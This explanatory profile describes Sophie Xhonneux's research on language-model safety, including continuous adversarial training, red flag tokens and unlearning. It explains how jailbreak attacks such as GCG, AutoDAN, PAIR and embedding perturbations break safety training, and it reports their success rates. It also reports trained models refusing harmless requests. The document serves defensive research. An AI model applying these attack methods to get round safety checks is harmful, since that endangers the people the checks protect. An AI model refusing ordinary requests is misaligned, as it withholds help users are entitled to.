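# Sophie Xhonneux: research on the robustness and safety of language models

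## Who is Sophie Xhonneux, and how did their research turn to AI safety?

Sophie Xhonneux is a doctoral researcher in machine learning at Université de Montréal and Mila, an artificial intelligence institute in Montreal. They work on large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chat assistants, which learn to predict the next piece of text. They mainly study how to keep these models following their safety training when someone is trying to break it. They are best known for a paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) showed that developers can train a model to resist attacks with far less computation if they perturb the numbers it uses to represent words, instead of searching for text that defeats it.

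In late November 2026, Mila's directory entry, *Portrait de Sophie Xhonneux*, still listed Xhonneux as a doctoral student at Université de Montréal. Its research topics include large language models as well as knowledge graphs and graph neural networks, which Xhonneux worked on before safety. *Sophie Xhonneux*, their profile on the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, gives their interests more narrowly as "LLM alignment and adversarial attacks/robustness". Neither page records a finished thesis, an internship or a later post.

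### Graphs and BioPathNet

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Each fact is a triplet of a head, a relation and a tail, for example (drug A, indication, disease B), where "indication" means that the drug treats the disease. Biomedical knowledge graphs hold millions of facts about genes, proteins, drugs and diseases, but they have many gaps because nobody has yet run most of the relevant experiments. Link prediction means estimating which missing facts are likely to be true, so that laboratories can decide what to test first.

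The usual approach gives every node in the graph an embedding, a list of numbers, and adjusts the lists until related nodes have similar ones. A drug and a disease that end up close together then make a plausible pair. Hu, Oleshko and colleagues, in *Enhancing link prediction in biomedical knowledge graphs with BioPathNet*, took another route. Their system, BioPathNet, learns a representation of the pair, and computes it from the chains of facts that connect the two nodes. For a relation $q$, a head $u$ and a tail $v$, it has the form

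$$h_q(u,v)=\bigoplus_{P:\,u\to v}\;\bigotimes_{e\in P} w_q(e)$$

Here $w_q(e)$ represents a single edge $e$, the "product" $\otimes$ combines the edges along one path $P$, and the "sum" $\oplus$ combines all the paths from $u$ to $v$. These operations don't have to be ordinary multiplication and addition. If $\otimes$ adds distances and $\oplus$ takes the minimum, the formula gives the length of the shortest path, which the classic Bellman–Ford algorithm computes. The algorithm starts at $u$ and passes partial results from neighbour to neighbour, one step further each round, so it never has to list the paths one by one. BioPathNet does the same, but a neural network learns the two operations from data, and a second, small network turns the result into a probability. BioPathNet takes this core from an earlier general-purpose method, NBFNet (neural Bellman–Ford network).

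The result resembles a set of soft logical rules. For example, if drug x treats disease y, and diseases y and w involve the same protein, then x is probably worth trying for w. A researcher can also look up which paths most influenced a prediction and judge whether they make biological sense, which isn't possible when the prediction is just a distance between two lists of numbers.

Hu and colleagues had to adapt the method to biomedical data. They trained the model to predict only the links of interest, such as those between drugs and diseases, and used a much larger background graph just to pass messages between nodes. They also made the false examples in training harder by pairing a disease with a wrong drug rather than, say, a random gene. The background graph mattered most on the drug task, which had about five million edges. NBFNet took more than 48 hours for a single pass through that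 task's training data, so the team gave up on running it.

To test BioPathNet on drugs, the team withheld the known treatments for a whole area of medicine and checked whether the model could recover them. For diseases of cell proliferation, such as cancers, 61.9% of the known drugs were among its top 20 suggestions out of some 7,000 candidates, compared with 53.9% for TxGNN, a leading earlier system. Results varied widely by area. A correct drug ranked in the top ten every time for adrenal gland diseases, but 30% of the time for cardiovascular disease. TxGNN did better than BioPathNet on contraindications, the drugs a patient should avoid, in three of five areas.

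The other tests covered the functions of genes, the targets of a class of RNA molecules that do not code for proteins, and "synthetic lethality", where losing two genes together kills a cell that could survive losing either one alone. Synthetic lethality is of interest for cancer drugs. On gene functions, the right answer ranked in the top ten 72% of the time, but a method using node embeddings came within about 3% of that figure, so the evidence for using paths is much stronger for drugs than for genes.

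The model proposed further uses of existing drugs against acute lymphoblastic leukaemia and Alzheimer's disease. Helmholtz Munich, the research centre that led the project, describes the system as a search for hidden connections in its announcement of 20 January, *BioPathNet* (2026). The system's suggestions for leukaemia, gastric cancer and Alzheimer's included established therapies and compounds already in clinical trials. This is decent evidence that the ranking is sensible, but it doesn't show that any particular drug works. Helmholtz Munich presents the system as a source of hypotheses, each of which still needs a test in the laboratory or the clinic. Hu and colleagues also found a mild bias in the drug task towards drugs and diseases with many known connections, which is a drawback in a tool for diseases that have no treatment yet.

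Xhonneux was not the first author, but the paper credits them and Annalisa Marsico, a group leader at Helmholtz Munich, with jointly supervising the work. This was a senior role for Xhonneux, who was still a doctoral student. The project began after Emy Yue Hu, a doctoral student in Munich, came to Mila to study air pollution, found the data inadequate, and looked for another question with her supervisors.

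Xhonneux is also the first-named author of *Deep Equilibrium Models For Algorithmic Reasoning*, a blog post from outside safety that Mila's *Portrait de Gauthier Gidel* lists. It is about teaching neural networks to carry out algorithms step by step. On CLRS, the benchmark for this, networks receive the number of steps in advance. Xhonneux and their co-authors wanted the network to determine that number itself, and argued that it should keep going until its answer stops changing, which is called reaching a fixed point. They reported partial success on several algorithms and trouble making the idea work reliably on all of them.

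### The turn to language models

Xhonneux's first safety paper, *In-Context Learning Can Re-learn Forbidden Tasks*, came out in February 2024, with Xhonneux as first author. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without further training. Xhonneux's page in ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine learning papers, also lists a workshop version from that summer's ICML conference, *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*. *Soft Prompt Threats* came out within days of the first paper and reached NeurIPS later that year. It showed that the safety training of openly available models can fail when an attacker controls the embeddings. The paper on continuous attacks followed in May and presented the two training methods now called CAT and CAPO.

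Xhonneux changed subject quickly, but the two lines of work overlapped. The first version of the BioPathNet study, *Path-based reasoning for biomedical knowledge graphs with BioPathNet* (2024), dates from August 2024, six months after the first safety paper, and the journal accepted the final version only in December 2025. Jian Tang, of Mila and the business school HEC Montréal, contributed to both lines of work as a co-author of the BioPathNet study and the in-context learning paper. Publication lists give only dates and names, so inferring from them why Xhonneux moved would be guesswork.

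dblp's *Sophie Xhonneux*, an entry in the main computer science bibliography, has eight distinct papers for 2024 and 2025, all of them about language models. Xhonneux is first author of three: the in-context learning paper, the one on continuous attacks, and one from 2025 on red flag tokens, which a model learns to produce when its own output is turning harmful. In machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work, so these are the papers to credit chiefly to them. They are a co-author of the other five. Besides *Soft Prompt Threats*, these are two critical papers on how the field tests safety, one on making models forget private data, and one on speeding up training from human feedback by running parts of it asynchronously.

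Gauthier Gidel and Leo Schwinn are each on six of the eight papers, and only the paper on asynchronous training has neither of them. Gidel is an assistant professor of computer science at Université de Montréal and a core member of Mila, and he previously worked at DeepMind. Mila lists his interests as game theory, optimisation and machine learning. Game theory suits the subject because training a model against an attacker is in effect a game between two players with opposite aims. LawZero, an AI safety non-profit in Montreal, also lists him as a team member in *Gauthier Gidel*.

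Schwinn works at the Technical University of Munich and its data science institute. Stephan Günnemann, at the same university, co-wrote five of the papers. David Dobre co-wrote three, and Alessandro Sordoni, of Microsoft Research and Mila, co-wrote one, the paper on continuous attacks. The safety research is therefore mostly a collaboration between Montreal and Munich, as BioPathNet was, though with different people in Munich. The bylines don't establish who supervises Xhonneux's doctorate, though Gidel would be an obvious guess.

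### The ideas behind the safety work

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, each a word or part of a word, so "toothbrush" might become "tooth" and "brush". The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The graph work represented drugs and genes in the same way. Embeddings are similar to map coordinates. Just as neighbouring towns have similar coordinates, "cup" and "mug" have similar embeddings, though an LLM typically uses thousands of numbers for each token rather than two.

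Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, including some that nobody would want it to repeat. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In safety fine-tuning, this dataset includes harmful requests paired with refusals. The resulting assistant will provide a soup recipe but politely refuse to explain how to poison the soup. Fine-tuning makes refusal the likely response to a certain kind of request, but it does not normally erase what the model had already learned about poisons, so a request that looks different enough may still get an answer.

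An adversarial attack exploits that gap with an input deliberately altered to make a model fail. Spammers have done this for decades. A filter that looks for "free money" will miss "fr3e m0ney", which any human can read. With an LLM, the failure is a harmful answer that the model has learned not to give.

Attackers can alter the input at two levels. A discrete attack consists of actual text, and finding one is hard because the attacker has to try whole strings, and a string that nearly works reveals little about which one will. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a string of just 20 tokens can take about $10^{90}$ forms. Search programs use shortcuts and do find strings that work, but they have to run the model a great many times.

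A continuous attack shifts the embeddings of the prompt by small amounts instead of changing its text. The attacker uses calculus to find the direction in which to move each number in the embeddings so that a harmful answer becomes more likely. The altered embeddings don't correspond to any text, so nobody can type such an attack into a chat window. The attacker needs access to the inside of the model, which its developers have, as does anyone who downloads a model with openly published parameters.

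That access makes continuous attacks useful for defence. In adversarial training, developers generate attacks against a model as it learns and train it to withstand them. They need new attacks at every step, so whether the method is practical depends largely on how much computation each attack takes.

A model that refused every request would never give a harmful answer, but it would be useless. Researchers therefore measure both resistance to attack and utility, meaning how well the model still does ordinary, harmless tasks. People are likely to stop using an assistant that won't explain how to kill weeds because the question contains the word "kill".

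## How does training on continuous attacks work, and how well does it hold up?

Adversarial training on text attacks is slow. GCG, a widely used search method, appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and improves it by trial and error, which can take hundreds of thousands of runs of the model to find one string. R2D2, which Xhonneux and colleagues call the first adversarial training method to make LLMs resist a variety of attacks, runs only five rounds of GCG at a time but still takes a lot of compute. Xhonneux and colleagues kept most of R2D2's recipe but trained on continuous attacks instead. They wanted to know whether a model that resists small shifts in its embeddings would also resist text attacks, which were not used in its training.

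### How CAT and CAPO work

As a formula, the contest between attacker and model looks like this:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in T(x)}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the right answer, $\theta$ the parameters of the model $f$, and $\mathcal L$ the loss, a number that rises as the model does worse. The attacker picks the most damaging change $\delta$ from an allowed set $T(x)$, and training then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the damage. The amount of computation needed depends mostly on $T(x)$, which for R2D2 consists of strings of tokens added to the prompt.

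CAT and CAPO instead let the attacker add a small vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token, as long as its length is at most $\epsilon$. The team set $\epsilon$ relative to the average length of the model's embeddings, at 5 to 10% according to the main text, although the appendix lists 30% for the two smallest models under CAT. The attacker aims for a particular harmful answer $\hat y$ and takes ten steps towards it:

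$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

At each step, every number in the embeddings moves up or down by a fixed amount $\alpha$, whichever makes the harmful answer more likely.

CAT then trains the model on three losses at once:

$$\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

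Training combines three losses. The toward loss moves the attacked model toward a safe answer, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The away loss moves it away from the harmful answer. The utility loss uses ordinary conversations $(x_u,y_u)$, seven for each harmful example, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The toward and away losses each carry half the weight of the utility loss.

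The team set a threshold for each of the first two losses, usually −5 for away and 0.5 for toward, below which further reductions have almost no effect on training. Without a threshold, a model can keep reducing the away loss by making an unlikely answer even less likely, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. In early experiments this loss dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. The toward loss caused similar problems.

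CAPO builds on preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, measured against the model it started from. If $f_{\theta_0}$ is that original model, CAPO minimises

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

The quantity $h$ is how much more strongly the new model prefers the safe answer while under attack than the original did without one. With $\beta=0.25$ the target for $h$ is 2, so the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one should grow by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. Going past the target costs as much as falling short, so the model gains nothing by running to extremes. (The published formula has a minus sign in front, apparently a leftover from the earlier loss that CAPO adapts. With a squared term it would push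 $h$ away from the target.)

Xhonneux and colleagues argue that this loss implicitly keeps the new model close to the original, which was already helpful, so CAPO can do without helpful data. This safeguard is indirect, because the formula compares the two models only on harmful requests and doesn't directly reward answering harmless ones.

### What it costs

An LLM processes a text in a forward pass, and a backward pass works out how to change the LLM's numbers. For one attack, R2D2 runs five rounds of search, each with 513 forward passes and one backward pass, which makes 2,570 passes. A continuous attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes, so R2D2 needs 128.5 times as many.

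Xhonneux and colleagues count 165,632,000 passes over all of training for R2D2, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. The paper's headline reduction of "299 times" compares R2D2 with CAPO, and the ratio for CAT is about 708. Part of the reduction comes from computing fewer attacks rather than using fewer passes per attack. By the paper's formulas, R2D2 computes 64,000 attacks during training, CAPO about 23,000 and CAT 6,240.

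The saving in money looks smaller than the 299-fold saving in passes. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) estimated in *MixAT* that training a 7-billion-parameter model cost $20 with CAT and $192 with R2D2, using the running time reported by R2D2's developers. That roughly tenfold saving is still a big practical improvement. Some of the gap between the two ratios probably arises because a pass count treats all passes as equal, whereas a graphics processor can test many of GCG's candidate strings at the same time.

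### The original results

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. To save memory, they compressed the models to 4 bits per parameter and trained small add-on matrices rather than all the weights. They tested each model on the first 40 requests in the test set of HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests with a classifier that judges the answers. Each request counts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences in the results mean little.

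They used three main attacks. GCG adds a suffix that looks like gibberish, AutoDAN evolves a readable prompt with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has a second LLM rewrite the request until the target complies. The table shows attack success rates for four of the models, and the share of 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", that each model answered.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
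|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | none | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma 2B | none | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | none | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| | CAPO | 20% | 0% | 7.5% | 64% |
| Zephyr-7B | none | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
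| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 97.5% |
| | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

The paper's table labels the Zephyr result as CAPO, but its utility scores match those for CAT in the accompanying chart, and the text also attributes the 10% against PAIR to CAT. For R2D2 against PAIR, Xhonneux and colleagues give 40% in the text but 60% in the table and chart, so 60% is more likely to be right. On the fifth model, Llama 2, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 42.5% to 5%.

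CAT worked well against GCG and AutoDAN on every model. Against PAIR, it made no difference to Phi-3-Mini and little to Mistral-7B, which still complied with 77.5% of requests. CAPO did much better on both, but the Mistral version refused about a third of the harmless requests, so the indirect safeguard evidently doesn't always work. The paper's claim of 100% robustness for Phi-3-Mini with CAPO applies to the three attacks in the table. Against a fourth attack, which filled the prompt with 64 examples of compliant answers, the same model failed 17.5% of the time, while the CAT version never failed.

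The models' scores on multiple-choice tests fell only slightly, by 0.2 to 3.6 points out of 100 on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They lost more in conversation. On MT-Bench, where another LLM marks answers out of ten, CAT lowered Zephyr's score from 7.28 to 5.51 and Gemma's from 5.76 to 4.64. R2D2's model did about as well as CAT's on these tests but refused most of the harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute the refusals to how it had learned to react to the phrasing of a request.

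The team acknowledges that the methods depend on the breadth and quality of the harmful examples and have many settings to tune, and that CAT's helpful data may shift the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. They lacked the computing power to try models with 70 billion parameters or more. They also warned that this kind of training could make people overconfident about safety.

### Does the protection carry over to text?

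The best evidence that the attacks matter is that fine-tuning on refusals without them had no measurable effect on GCG. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO's training on unaltered prompts, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points for Gemma and rose by 2.5 points for Phi-3-Mini, a change of one request in each case. Even a crude attack may be enough, since training Gemma with one attack step instead of ten still cut GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, though it reduced utility slightly more.

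The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between how well models resist continuous attacks and how well they resist GCG. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the correlation appears to rest on only four data points. With four points, the p-value of a correlation $r$ is $1-r$, so p = 0.0075 means $r=0.9925$, which rounds to the reported figure. With five points, p would be nearer 0.001. The chart also colours its points by perturbation size, and a companion chart lists four sizes. All the points are versions of one model, Gemma trained with CAPO, and at one end of the range the model is useless, scoring about zero on MMLU. A single extreme point like that can produce a very high correlation. The result is consistent with protection carrying over to GCG, but it doesn't cover PAIR or other models.

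Two years later, Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offered a first theoretical explanation. They studied a much simpler network that learns linear relationships from $N$ examples in its prompt, and an attacker who shifts $M$ of those examples by up to $\rho$. They trained the network on perturbed embeddings, as CAT does, and proved a ceiling on its error $\mathcal R$ when the attacker changes the raw inputs instead:

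$$\mathcal R\;\le\;\mathcal O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal O(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ measure how much the embedding step stretches the inputs in different directions. A larger training perturbation $\epsilon$ increases the denominator and so lowers the upper bound, but the bound also has a constant term that $\epsilon$ doesn't reduce. The result shows how protection can carry over from one space to the other, though the setting is very different from a real LLM. The attacker in the proof makes small numerical shifts, while a person attacking a chatbot can rewrite the whole request.

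When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the bound on the perturbation, the continuous attack broke every model they had trained. *Soft Prompt Threats* had shown that anyone who downloads an open model can run such an attack, so CAT mainly helps against people who can only send text.

### What later studies found

In *MixAT* (NeurIPS 2025), Dékány and colleagues tested CAT more harshly, again on 40 HarmBench requests. They tried each request plainly and with six kinds of attack, and counted it as broken if any attempt worked. This reflects a defender's situation better than an average does, since an attacker needs only one success. The table shows the share of requests broken for each model, first undefended and then after CAT.

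| Model | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | Any attack, after MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85% → 5% | 97.5% → 42.5% | 100% → 70% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 80% → 37.5% | 95% → 80% | 100% → 95% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.5% → 7.5% | 67.5% → 70% | 90% → 82.5% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% → 20% | 77.5% → 75% | 100% → 82.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% → 5% | 82.5% → 72.5% | 100% → 92.5% | 15% |
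| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% → 12.5% | 97.5% → 65% | 100% → 82.5% | 7.5% |

On newer and larger models, CAT still worked against GCG but remained weak against rewording. MixAT tries to fix this weakness by rewriting some of the harmful requests in persuasive language, then applying CAT's continuous attack to the embeddings of the rewritten versions. This teaches the model to resist perturbations around many phrasings of a request, and takes about as much compute as CAT.

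Some of these figures are very noisy. When Dékány and colleagues ran PAIR three times against the same Zephyr model trained with CAT, it succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the time. The original paper's 10% falls within that range, so the two studies don't really conflict. On 240 requests, PAIR succeeded 20.8% of the time. At least one attack worked on 56.2% of those requests, even without GCG, which was too slow to run on so many. With MixAT, at least one attack worked on 6.7%.

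Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues developed at about the same time as CAT, is the method most similar to it. It perturbs the numbers in a model's inner layers rather than its input embeddings. Casper and colleagues' attacks were meant only to disrupt the model, whereas CAT's attacks and those in later versions of latent adversarial training are meant to produce a specific harmful answer. At least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests to a publicly released Llama-3-8B trained with latent adversarial training, compared with 82.5% for CAT, but Dékány and colleagues got 67.5% when they retrained the model with the public code.

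Günnemann and Schwinn, two of CAT's co-authors, have since argued that the main problem is the training data. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), written with Chengzhi Hu (not the Hu of the BioPathNet study), Dornbusch and others, they point out that CAT searches thoroughly around each harmful request but trains on only a few requests. They used a diffusion LLM, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write prompts that would naturally lead to a given harmful answer. Against Llama-3-8B trained with a modified CAT, without the caps or a fixed bound on the perturbations, GCG succeeded 4% of the time and PAIR 13%. The generated prompts succeeded 88% of the time against that model and 92% against Qwen2.5-14B.

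The team then trained models on such prompts with CAT's perturbations added, which cut those rates to 32% and 14%. When Llama-3-8B was trained on the prompts alone, an attack that tries many random variations of a request worked 88% of the time. With the perturbations added, it never worked. Continuous attacks and better data therefore each seem to give protection that the other can't give by itself.

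CAT now appears to reduce helpfulness more than it seemed to in 2024. *MixAT* reports that on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests written to catch needless refusals, Qwen2.5-32B answered 98.8% before CAT and 42% after it. Training with MixAT instead gave a only slightly better result, 47.2%. Fu and Wang found CAT much stronger against PAIR than Dékány and colleagues had, with PAIR succeeding between 4.4% and 15.2% of the time on six models. But the quality of conversation fell sharply on most of them. An LLM judge preferred Mistral-7B to an older reference model 91% of the time before CAT and 16% after it. Fu and Wang's own variant of CAT, which also evens out the $\sigma_i$ in the embedding step, raised this to 29% but made Llama-3.1-8B worse.

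CAPO's results have been harder to reproduce. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) used the public code to retrain models with CAT and CAPO. On Mistral-7B, CAPO's average failure rate across three kinds of attack and plain harmful requests was 44%, against 10% for CAT. The CAPO model answered 67.5% of harmful requests that came with no attack. On Llama 2, however, CAPO resisted everything they tried. Their own method, which gives more weight to the examples a model handles worst, lowered CAPO's failure rate on Mistral to about 21%. They did not test PAIR, the attack against which CAPO had performed best in the original paper.

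The largest model that any of these teams trained with CAT is Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. None of them tried CAT on a model released after 2024.

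## What other training methods has Xhonneux worked on since?

In early 2025, Xhonneux and four co-authors tried a gentler approach than training a model to refuse, as CAT does. The model still answers, but it adds a warning that the company running it can act on.

### Red flag tokens

In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) gave language models one extra token, the red flag token, and trained them to produce it when their own output is harmful or about to become so. If someone tricks a model into explaining how to poison a soup, the model may well write the explanation, but the provider can look for the token and withhold the answer before the user sees it.

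Training a model to refuse means replacing one whole answer with another, which can damage the model's other abilities. Refusal also depends heavily on the first few words, because a model that has started to comply tends to continue. The model can output a flag at any point in its answer, so each token is another chance to catch the problem.

Many providers already run a second model, a classifier, to check the first one's answers. The flag needs no second model, and the team hopes it will keep up better as models improve. For example, a model that knows a rare language well enough to answer a harmful request in it should also be able to tell that the answer is harmful, whereas a weaker classifier might not understand the answer.

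The early version of the paper lists Xhonneux and David Dobre as equal contributors. The team presented the work as *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) at BuildingTrust, a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR. In October 2025 they changed "Detection" in the title to "Mitigation" and the order of authors to Dobre, Mehrnaz Mofakhami, Xhonneux, Schwinn and Gidel.

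For each training example, the team takes a harmful request $x$ with a harmful answer $\hat y$ and picks a random position $i$ in the answer. The model then learns from three losses, which the early version weights as follows:

$$\mathcal L=3\,\mathcal L_{\text{flag}}+\mathcal D_{\text{after}}+8\,\mathcal D_{\text{harmless}}$$

The first loss teaches the model to produce the flag within harmful text:

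$$\mathcal L_{\text{flag}}=-\sum_{j=k}^{i}\log f_\theta(\text{flag}\mid x,\hat y_{<j})$$

It falls as the model gives the flag a higher probability at each position from $k$ to $i$. For two of the three models, the team set $k$ to 16 tokens into the answer. If training starts at the first token, the model can base the flag only on the request, and it tends to flag its own refusals too.

The second loss keeps the text after the flag as it would have been:

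$$\mathcal D_{\text{after}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(\hat y_{\ge i}\mid x,\hat y_{<i},\text{flag})\,\big\|\,f_{\theta_0}(\hat y_{\ge i}\mid x,\hat y_{<i})\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Here it compares the new model's predictions after a flag with the original model's predictions without one. Half the time, the team hid the request and the earlier part of the answer from the new model, so it had to learn to store information about them in the flag.

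The third loss, $\mathcal D_{\text{harmless}}$, makes the same comparison on ordinary conversations, where the new model should behave like the old one. None of the three losses makes a harmful answer more likely, so developers can combine the method with training that teaches refusal.

The provider can block an answer before the flag appears in the text. At every step a language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the provider can stop the answer as soon as the flag's probability passes a threshold. The early version uses a threshold of 0.001 for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5 and 0.01 for Mistral. With thresholds this low, checking the probability catches far more than waiting for the flag to be printed. A model that gave the flag a probability of 0.001 at each of 100 tokens would print it only about 10% of the time.

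A lower threshold makes the filter stricter but causes more false alarms on harmless answers. The provider could also add a constant $b$ to the flag's score before the model converts its scores to probabilities, which multiplies the odds of the flag by $e^b$. Xhonneux and colleagues preferred the threshold because it was simpler and worked well.

### How well the flags work

In the early version, the team tested the three models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and 159 harmless ones. They counted a defence as successful if the model refused or the flag passed its threshold. The team compared their method with the models' original safety training, with CAT retrained on the same data, and with a flag that always comes at the start of the answer. They adapted the flag-first method from work by Jain and colleagues, who used special tokens to mark whether a model was about to refuse.

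Someone using a chatbot over the internet could realistically carry out two of the attacks: starting the model's answer for it, and asking repeatedly until it fails to refuse. The other two were white-box attacks, which need access to the model's internals. One was a continuous attack with no limit on its size, and the other disabled the internal signal behind refusals.

Flag training left the models' utility nearly unchanged, both on multiple-choice tests and on harmless requests. At about the same utility, CAT did worse than the flags against some of the attacks. This is encouraging, but the flagged models could succeed by refusing or by raising the flag, while CAT could only refuse. When an attacker had written the start of the answer, the flagged models could also check that part. A real provider could do this too, so the test is realistic, but the baselines don't include CAT plus a separate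 classifier, which would have been a closer match.

The team trained the models only on single exchanges. To see whether the flag would work in longer conversations, they added harmful requests to the end of harmless chats. The flag's probability stayed low during harmless answers and rose sharply when the content turned harmful. Longer chats didn't weaken this pattern.

The method can also help when a provider lets customers fine-tune a model through an online service. A customer can use a small number of harmful examples to strip out its safety training. Xhonneux and colleagues stored the changes made by flag training in a separate module of add-on matrices, which the provider can apply after the customer has finished:

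$$\theta=\theta_0+\Delta_{\text{customer}}+m\,\Delta_{\text{flag}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of times the provider adds the module. In tests on Llama 3.2 3B, adding the module restored a significant part of the lost safety. CAT's changes can also go into a module, and the two modules worked better together than either alone.

The module would be of little use if it also undid what honest customers had taught the model, so the team tested it on the same model after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning raised the model's score from 24.1% to 61.0%. The score was 62.2% with the module added once and 59.4% with it added twice. This is good evidence that the module preserves what the model learned, but only for one skill on one small model.

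The flags can't protect a model from an attacker who holds its parameters, because the attacker can read a harmful answer whether or not it is flagged. The white-box tests were therefore meant to find the method's limits, and it failed some of them on two of the three models. Another version of the paper adds GCG, also a white-box attack. The flags did considerably better against it than the original safety training, but the team says they still don't defend very well.

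The method also has many settings, and the team did little tuning because they trained each model on a single graphics processor. They expect better tuning to improve the results. As with CAT, what the model learns to flag depends on the harmful examples in its training data. A stricter threshold still reduces utility somewhat after hostile fine-tuning.

### Forgetting through model collapse

Privacy law can require a company to remove someone's data from a model, but retraining an LLM from scratch without that data usually costs too much. Researchers have therefore developed "unlearning" methods that change the existing model. Many of these train the model on the answer it should forget, to make that answer less likely. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue that this uses the private data again and can leave traces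 of it. Xhonneux is second author of the paper, which appeared at ICLR in 2026.

Their alternative uses model collapse, the loss of variety that occurs when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 5% of the time, and its next version trains only on 20 of the first model's answers. There is a 36% chance that none of the 20 is that answer. If so, a new version that copies the frequencies in its training data will never give it. Researchers normally try to prevent model collapse, but Scholten and colleagues deliberately cause it for chosen questions.

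For each question $q$ whose answer the model should forget, it generates several answers. A reward function scores them by how much they differ from $y$, the answer it gave before unlearning:

$$r(x)=1-\text{ROUGE-L}(x,y)$$

ROUGE-L is the share of the words in $y$ that reappear in the same order in $x$, so an answer with no words in common scores 1. In practice the team picks the highest-scoring answer $\hat x$ and trains the model on it, then repeats the process with fresh answers. A second term trains the model on the correct answers to questions that it should still be able to answer:

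$$p_{t+1}=\arg\max_p\;\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{keep}}[\log p(x\mid q)]+\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}[\log p(\hat x\mid q)]$$

A larger $\lambda$ protects utility but can weaken the forgetting. In each round, probability shifts from answers similar to the original to answers unlike it. Scholten and colleagues prove that the average reward converges to its maximum if the model initially gives some top-scoring answer a non-zero probability. The proof assumes no sampling error, whereas in the 20-answer example sampling error makes the answer disappear. The guarantee therefore comes from selecting the answers rather than from the usual form of collapse.

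The method never trains on the private answer as a target, but it can still use some private data. If the model has memorised a fact, its original answer $y$ will contain that fact. The team acknowledges that the first answers the model generates may also contain sensitive information, but argues that the model soon moves away from it.

They tested the method on TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers on 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from training on the dataset. The team trained three models with up to 12 billion parameters on all of it, then tried to remove the answers to 400 questions. They compared their method with six others, trying 100 combinations of settings for each. Their method gave a better trade-off between forgetting and utility on all three models, although they left two of the others out of the tests on the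 largest model because of the cost.

The main measure of forgetting was again ROUGE-L, this time against the correct answer. This favours a method that trains the model to reduce its overlap with an answer it had learned, so the separate tests for leaks are more persuasive. In those tests, the team generated 100 answers to each question and kept the one closest to the correct answer. Their method leaked much less than most of the others. A model trained to say "I don't know" also did well at first, but it revealed a great deal when the testers started its answer for it.

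Training against the correct answer can reveal it in another way. The team turned 84 of the questions into multiple choice and checked which option each model gave the lowest probability. After NPO, a common unlearning method, this was often the correct answer, so an attacker could recover the "forgotten" fact by picking the least likely option. The collapse method left no such pattern.

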